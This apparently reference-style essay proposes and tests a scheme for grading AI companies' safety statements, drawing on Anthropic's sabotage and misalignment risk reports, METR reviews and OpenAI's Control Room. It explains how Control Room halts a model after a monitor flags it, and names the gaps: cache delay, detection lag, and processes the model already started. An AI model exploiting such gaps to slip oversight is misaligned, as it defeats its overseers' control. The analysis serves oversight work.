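Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. A company has less reason to fix its argument if reviewers keep accepting the conclusion, and readers who see only that METR agreed won't know that some of the claims are weak.

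### The 2025 pilot and OpenAI's safety cases

Anthropic first tried this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was described as practice for obligations that the company might later have under its policy, and it rated the risk as of early summer 2025 "very low". Anthropic relied on two general points: Claude Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and it probably couldn't carry out complex sabotage reliably without being noticed. Anthropic didn't think these points were enough by themselves, so it also examined the main pathways to sabotage one at a time.

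The pilot already depended on something like Claim 1, but readers had to infer this. The 2026 layout makes the dependence much easier to see, which is useful even though there is still little evidence for the claim.

METR had more influence on the pilot's argument than on the August 2026 one. An internal Anthropic team reviewed the pilot, as did METR (2025), which read drafts and obtained further evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times as a result. METR agreed with the overall rating and found the redactions justified on balance. Jurkovic's team had only the report to work from, so it could point out gaps in the 2026 argument but couldn't fill them.

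OpenAI is introducing safety cases at an earlier stage. Its September 2026 guidelines were about training, and in November it said it required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case written at one of those points can stop a model from going further. Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, describes models that were already in use on the date it covers.

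Anthropic holds a separate review before its staff start using a new model, and it first tried Model 2 internally in places with better controls. But according to Mowshowitz, this review is much shorter than the risk report, consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and relies on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz suggests the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use. Feakins and colleagues would presumably agree, since they want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

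But OpenAI's rule commits it to a procedure, and a weak argument can pass a review. Outsiders can dispute Claim 1 because Anthropic published it. To judge OpenAI's arguments the same way, they would need to read its safety cases.

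## What would a combined grading scheme look like, and would it work?

GRADE rates evidence from trials, the IPCC's scales express probabilities, and the intelligence ratings assess sources, but none of them covers promises. Grading a whole risk report requires parts of all three. The scheme below combines the parts that worked when applied to company statements. It is original to this reference, so no company or regulator uses it and nobody has tested it.

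| Step | Applies to | What the grader writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the kind | Every statement | Commitment, finding, judgement, forecast, aspiration or recommendation, after splitting mixed sentences |
| 2. Grade it | Commitment | Firmness from 0 to 4, set by the easiest way out |
| | Finding | Certainty of evidence: strong, fair, weak or very weak |
| | Judgement or forecast | Likelihood, as a range of numbers for a stated period, or "not stated". Separately, confidence: strong, fair, weak or very weak |
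| | Aspiration | Who could recognise success: anyone, only the company, or nobody |
| | Recommendation | No grade |
| 3. Record who could check it | Every statement | Anyone, chosen outsiders or only the company, and whether anybody has |
| 4. Write what would change the grade | Every statement | An event or a piece of evidence, with a date if possible |

To grade a finding, the grader asks how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

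| Certainty | How many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Strong | 20 or more |
| Fair | 5 to 20 |
| Weak | 2 to 5 |
| Very weak | Less than 2 |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, though a ratio of 20 fits the 3/n rule for tests with no failures. A perfect safeguard is about 20 times as likely to pass 300 tests in a row as one that fails 1% of the time. Graders will seldom have enough data to calculate the ratio, but they can usually estimate it roughly. GRADE's five reasons for rating down evidence are still useful as a list of ways the evidence might mislead.

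Grading evidence by its likelihood ratio avoids two of GRADE's problems with company evidence. A single working attack is strong evidence that a safeguard has a flaw, even without a comparison group, because the attack would be very unlikely to work otherwise. A test that deceptive models pass almost as often as honest ones is very weak evidence of honesty, however many questions it contains.

The grader rates confidence in a judgement with the same four words, but also considers how much informed people disagree and whether the company's reasons all depend on one assumption.

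The third step adapts the disclosure tiers that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for safety claims in research papers. They model part of their proposal on the badges that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, gives to papers. Those badges distinguish evidence that is available from evidence that somebody has reviewed. The combined scheme records both because a log can be public without anyone having checked it.

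### Six statements, graded

| Statement | Kind and grade | Who could check | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every 3–6 months | Commitment, level 3 | Anyone | A law requiring the reports, or a new exception |
| Anthropic will delay development if it is clearly ahead | Commitment, level 1 | Only Anthropic | A duty to publish whether it thinks it is ahead, and why |
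| Anthropic aims to finish a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | Aspiration, success recognisable only by the company | Only Anthropic | A published pass mark and a count that outsiders could check |
| Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment "low" | Judgement, likelihood not stated, confidence fair | Chosen outsiders | A probability for a stated period, or a more capable model |
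| AI models of mid-2025 did not double novices' success in a laboratory trial | Finding, weak | Anyone, for the arithmetic | A larger trial |
| OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds | Finding, fair | Only OpenAI, unless it invites someone | A log of timed stops |

Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy in February 2026 and its second on 14 August, so the next is due by 14 February 2027. If it is late, Anthropic will have broken its promise without making the promise any less firm.

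The policy also requires a report to describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report described them as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before it was published. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day allowance on 8 July, about five weeks before using it. It gave a sensible reason, which was that it wanted reports to be thorough without having to add very recent changes at short notice. But the episode shows that, at level 3, the company can publicly change a rule and then comply with the new one.

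The promise to delay gets level 1 because Anthropic makes every judgement the promise depends on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the same complaint about the whole policy: "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether the promise applies. It could raise the promise to level 2 without giving up any control by stating in each risk report what lead it thinks it has.

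The security goal has a date and a list, but it is harder to check than it looks because Anthropic doesn't say how many items make a "strong majority". On a list of 50, it might mean 30 or 45. The list can also grow. In October the company added goals on the physical security of data centres and on platform security, probably for good reasons. But if it had finished 40 of 50 items and then added 20 more, its score would drop from 80% to 57% without any loss of security. Adding and finishing easy items would raise the score with little gain in security.

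A deeper problem with counting is that an attacker needs only one weak link, which could easily be among the unfinished items. Anthropic itself introduces the goal by saying that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link".

Success is much easier to recognise for another Roadmap goal. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish either a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one. Anyone will be able to check whether it has done so, but the goal is easy to meet because the explanation alone counts as success. An aspiration's grade shows only whether people could recognise success, so a trivial goal can get the best grade.

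Neither Anthropic nor its outside reviewers gave a probability for the misalignment rating. A grader should write "not stated" rather than supply a number, because readers would soon attribute that number to Anthropic. Confidence is fair for the conclusion but weak for Anthropic's argument. This is in line with the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

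More people inside Anthropic could check the rating. The policy requires the company to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, though until July the company promised to show it to all staff with ordinary clearance. Those employees can raise concerns, but they work for the company whose claim they would be checking, so their silence is only weak evidence that the claim is right.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, four of 77 novices with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core tasks. Those counts are strong evidence of what happened in the trial, but weaker evidence that AI did not double the success rate. Even using the underlying success rates that best fit each possibility, the result is only about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled success. The counts would be very weak evidence for a claim about today's models. Anyone can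 redo this arithmetic, but repeating the trial would require the same older models with their filters off, which only the companies can provide.

### Can OpenAI stop a model in 35 seconds?

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". This is a finding, because someone could disprove it by timing the system, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to being as fast next year.

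*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains where the number comes from. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time that job requests more output from the model, the system checks the job's permission and rejects the request. Stopping can be delayed because the system stores permissions temporarily in a cache instead of checking them afresh every time. OpenAI says the delay is at most 35 seconds and wants to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system rejects all requests from the jobs it covers.

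This explanation makes the claim more believable than the number alone would. If stored permissions expire on a fixed schedule, the delay has a limit that doesn't depend on what the model is doing. That supports a grade of fair, but not strong while OpenAI is the only source, because a safeguard can work as designed and still be switched off somewhere, as Anthropic found with its contractors. If OpenAI published 300 independent timed stops, some of them during failures of other systems, and none took longer than 35 seconds, there would be strong evidence that fewer than 1% of stops take longer than 35 seconds.

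The claim also covers only the time after a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. If it took ten minutes to notice a problem, the model would have had ten minutes and 35 seconds to act. Control Room stops only the model's output, so a program the model had already started might keep running.

Where the system applies also matters. OpenAI says Control Room connects every job in its research infrastructure that runs a model. According to 凤凰网, the rule that blocks output when Control Room fails covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is still extending it to other research. Public products run on a different system with its own way to shut models down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, use inside the company and public release as separate stages with different safeguards, so a figure for research may not apply to the other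 two. The research figure would be weak evidence for the much broader claim that OpenAI can stop a dangerous model within 35 seconds.

### Would the grades do more harm than good?

Almost every important claim might get a poor grade. Other grading schemes have produced low scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index on which AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency, and three companies failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Poor grades may be accurate, but if 90 of 100 findings were graded very weak, a reader couldn't tell from the grades which of the 90 to trust more.

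As the laboratory trial shows, splitting claims helps because the same evidence can be strong for a narrow claim and very weak for a broad one. The fourth step also helps, because a company that sees "weak" next to "would become strong after 300 timed stops" knows how to raise the grade. If the grades still bunched together, asking graders to rank the claims would be better than using levels.

Companies might also write their frameworks to score well on the rubric. Sometimes that would be a good thing, since the simplest way to raise a promise from level 1 to level 2 is to publish reasons. But a company could also make firm promises about trivial things, or stop making difficult ones. Suppose a framework has five commitments at level 3 and five at level 1, for an average of 2. If the company deletes the five weak ones, the average rises to 3 even though the company has promised less. The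 scheme should therefore never average a company's grades.

A grading scheme needs a different remedy for subjects that a company doesn't mention. Vishwarupe and colleagues foresee that some authors might avoid their rules by never claiming that a model has a dangerous ability, so they apply the rules to any paper that reports a test for such an ability, whatever the result. Graders of company documents could similarly start with a fixed list of subjects, such as security and internal use, and write "no statement" where a company has left one out. Graders should also choose which sentences to grade, because companies would pick the flattering ones.

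The objection about false precision is harder to answer. "Level 2" looks like a measurement, though two careful people might disagree about it. Describing evidence in words instead of inventing probabilities reduces the problem, and so does printing both graders' answers when they differ. If graders are often one level apart, a 2 should appear as "1 to 3". But that range covers most of the scale, so a reader might do just as well with the written reasons and no grade.

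Graders may also benefit from giving poor grades if they want stricter laws, or good grades if they hope to be hired by an AI company. Anthropic's policy has some useful rules for choosing outside reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in the company, be relatives or partners of its staff, or live with them. An organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. However, the policy allows friendships with staff, and Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

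Few people understand these systems without having worked with the companies or campaigned about them, so it would be unrealistic to require graders with no interests. It would be better to pair graders with opposing interests. If a former employee and a campaigner for regulation both put a promise at level 1, their agreement is stronger evidence that the grade is right than agreement between two campaigners would be.

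The most dangerous misreading is that low certainty means low risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gave four risk ratings, none above "low", and Axios summarised the result as risks that were still low, but not as low as before. If a grader adds "low certainty" to a rating like that, a hurried reader could take it as support for the rating, when it is a reason to doubt it. The scheme therefore uses "weak" where GRADE uses "low". It would be safer still to write the grade as a sentence, such as "There is only weak evidence that this risk is low." An experiment could test whether readers understand that sentence any better.

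### How much would two graders agree?

A scheme is of little use if the grade depends mainly on who does the grading. Cohen's kappa can measure this for two graders. Suppose they sort the same 100 statements:

| | Grader B: commitment | Grader B: aspiration | Grader B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: commitment | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Grader A: aspiration | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| Grader A: other | 4 | 3 | 33 | 40 |
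| Total | 40 | 25 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 14 + 33 = 77 statements, or 77%. To find the chance rate, multiply the shares that the two graders put in each category and add the results:

0.40 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.35

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.77 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.65

The table is more useful than the single number because it shows where the graders disagreed. In 14 of the 23 disagreements, they confused commitments with aspirations, so better instructions on that distinction would help most.

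Kappa counts every disagreement equally, which doesn't suit a scale like firmness, where grades of 2 and 3 are close to agreement. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. In its simplest form, on a five-level scale, a gap of four levels counts four times as much as a gap of one.

The estimate also becomes more precise as the graders compare more statements. With 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.52 to 0.77. With 400, it narrows to about 0.58 to 0.71.

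In the scorecard on White House promises by Wang and colleagues, the two graders' agreement works out to a kappa of about 0.51. They answered only yes-or-no questions about what a company had disclosed. Grading the strength of a claim takes more judgement, so agreement under a combined scheme could well be lower, although clearer definitions might offset some of the drop.

Language models could grade thousands of statements cheaply, and the same model would probably be fairly consistent. That consistency would be weak evidence that the scheme works, because a model that misapplies "firmness" in the same way every time will also give consistent grades. Models from different companies may also share mistakes if they were trained on similar text, and a model would sometimes be grading its own developer. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments,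 developers should thoroughly consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anyone using AI graders should consider the same risk.

### A study that would test the scheme

A fair test needs a comparison group, because people might agree just as well without the scheme. Researchers could draw 400 statements, with roughly equal numbers of each kind, from the frameworks, system cards and risk reports of at least four companies, and remove the companies' names. They would then randomly assign 30 people to two groups of 15. One group would grade each statement with the scheme, and the other would only read it with its context. Both groups would then rate, from 1 to 5, how far a reader could rely on the statement. If each person took 80 statements, every statement could be rated by three people in each group.

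The main result would be whether the group with the scheme agreed more on that final rating. Cohen's kappa handles only two graders, so the researchers would need a related measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which works with more graders even when they rate different statements. Within the group that used the scheme, they could also measure agreement on the kinds and on the grades separately.

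Because 15 people can agree and still be wrong, the researchers should also wait a year and check what happened to the commitments and forecasts. A company can hardly be caught breaking a level 1 promise, so in a simple count, companies might appear to keep their weakest promises best. To avoid this, ordinary readers should write down at the start what they expect the company to do. A year later, judges who haven't seen the grades should decide whether it did. If companies met expectations for 90% of firm promises and 70% of weak ones, the study would need about 62 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

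A larger group of ordinary readers could help test whether the grade "risk low, certainty low" reassures people too much. Some would see a claim with that grade, others would see it worded as "There is only weak evidence that this risk is low", and the rest would see it with no grade. Everyone would estimate the risk and say how easily new evidence might change their estimate. If "risk low, certainty low" made people feel safer than no grade did, nobody should publish grades in that form.

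Language models could grade the statements as a separate group. Each should grade every statement several times with the company's name changed, to check whether its grades favour its own developer. For forecasts and promises, the researchers should use only those whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. Otherwise a model might appear to have predicted an outcome that was in its training data.

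The researchers should publish in advance what would count as failure. If people using the scheme agreed with each other no more than people without it, the scheme would only have added work. If they agreed on the kinds of statement but not on the grades, the researchers should keep the classification and drop the grading. The variant of GRADE predicted later medical results only slightly better than guessing. If the scheme's grades were reliable but predicted what companies did no better than that, readers could use them to describe a document but shouldn't rely on them to decide whom to trust.
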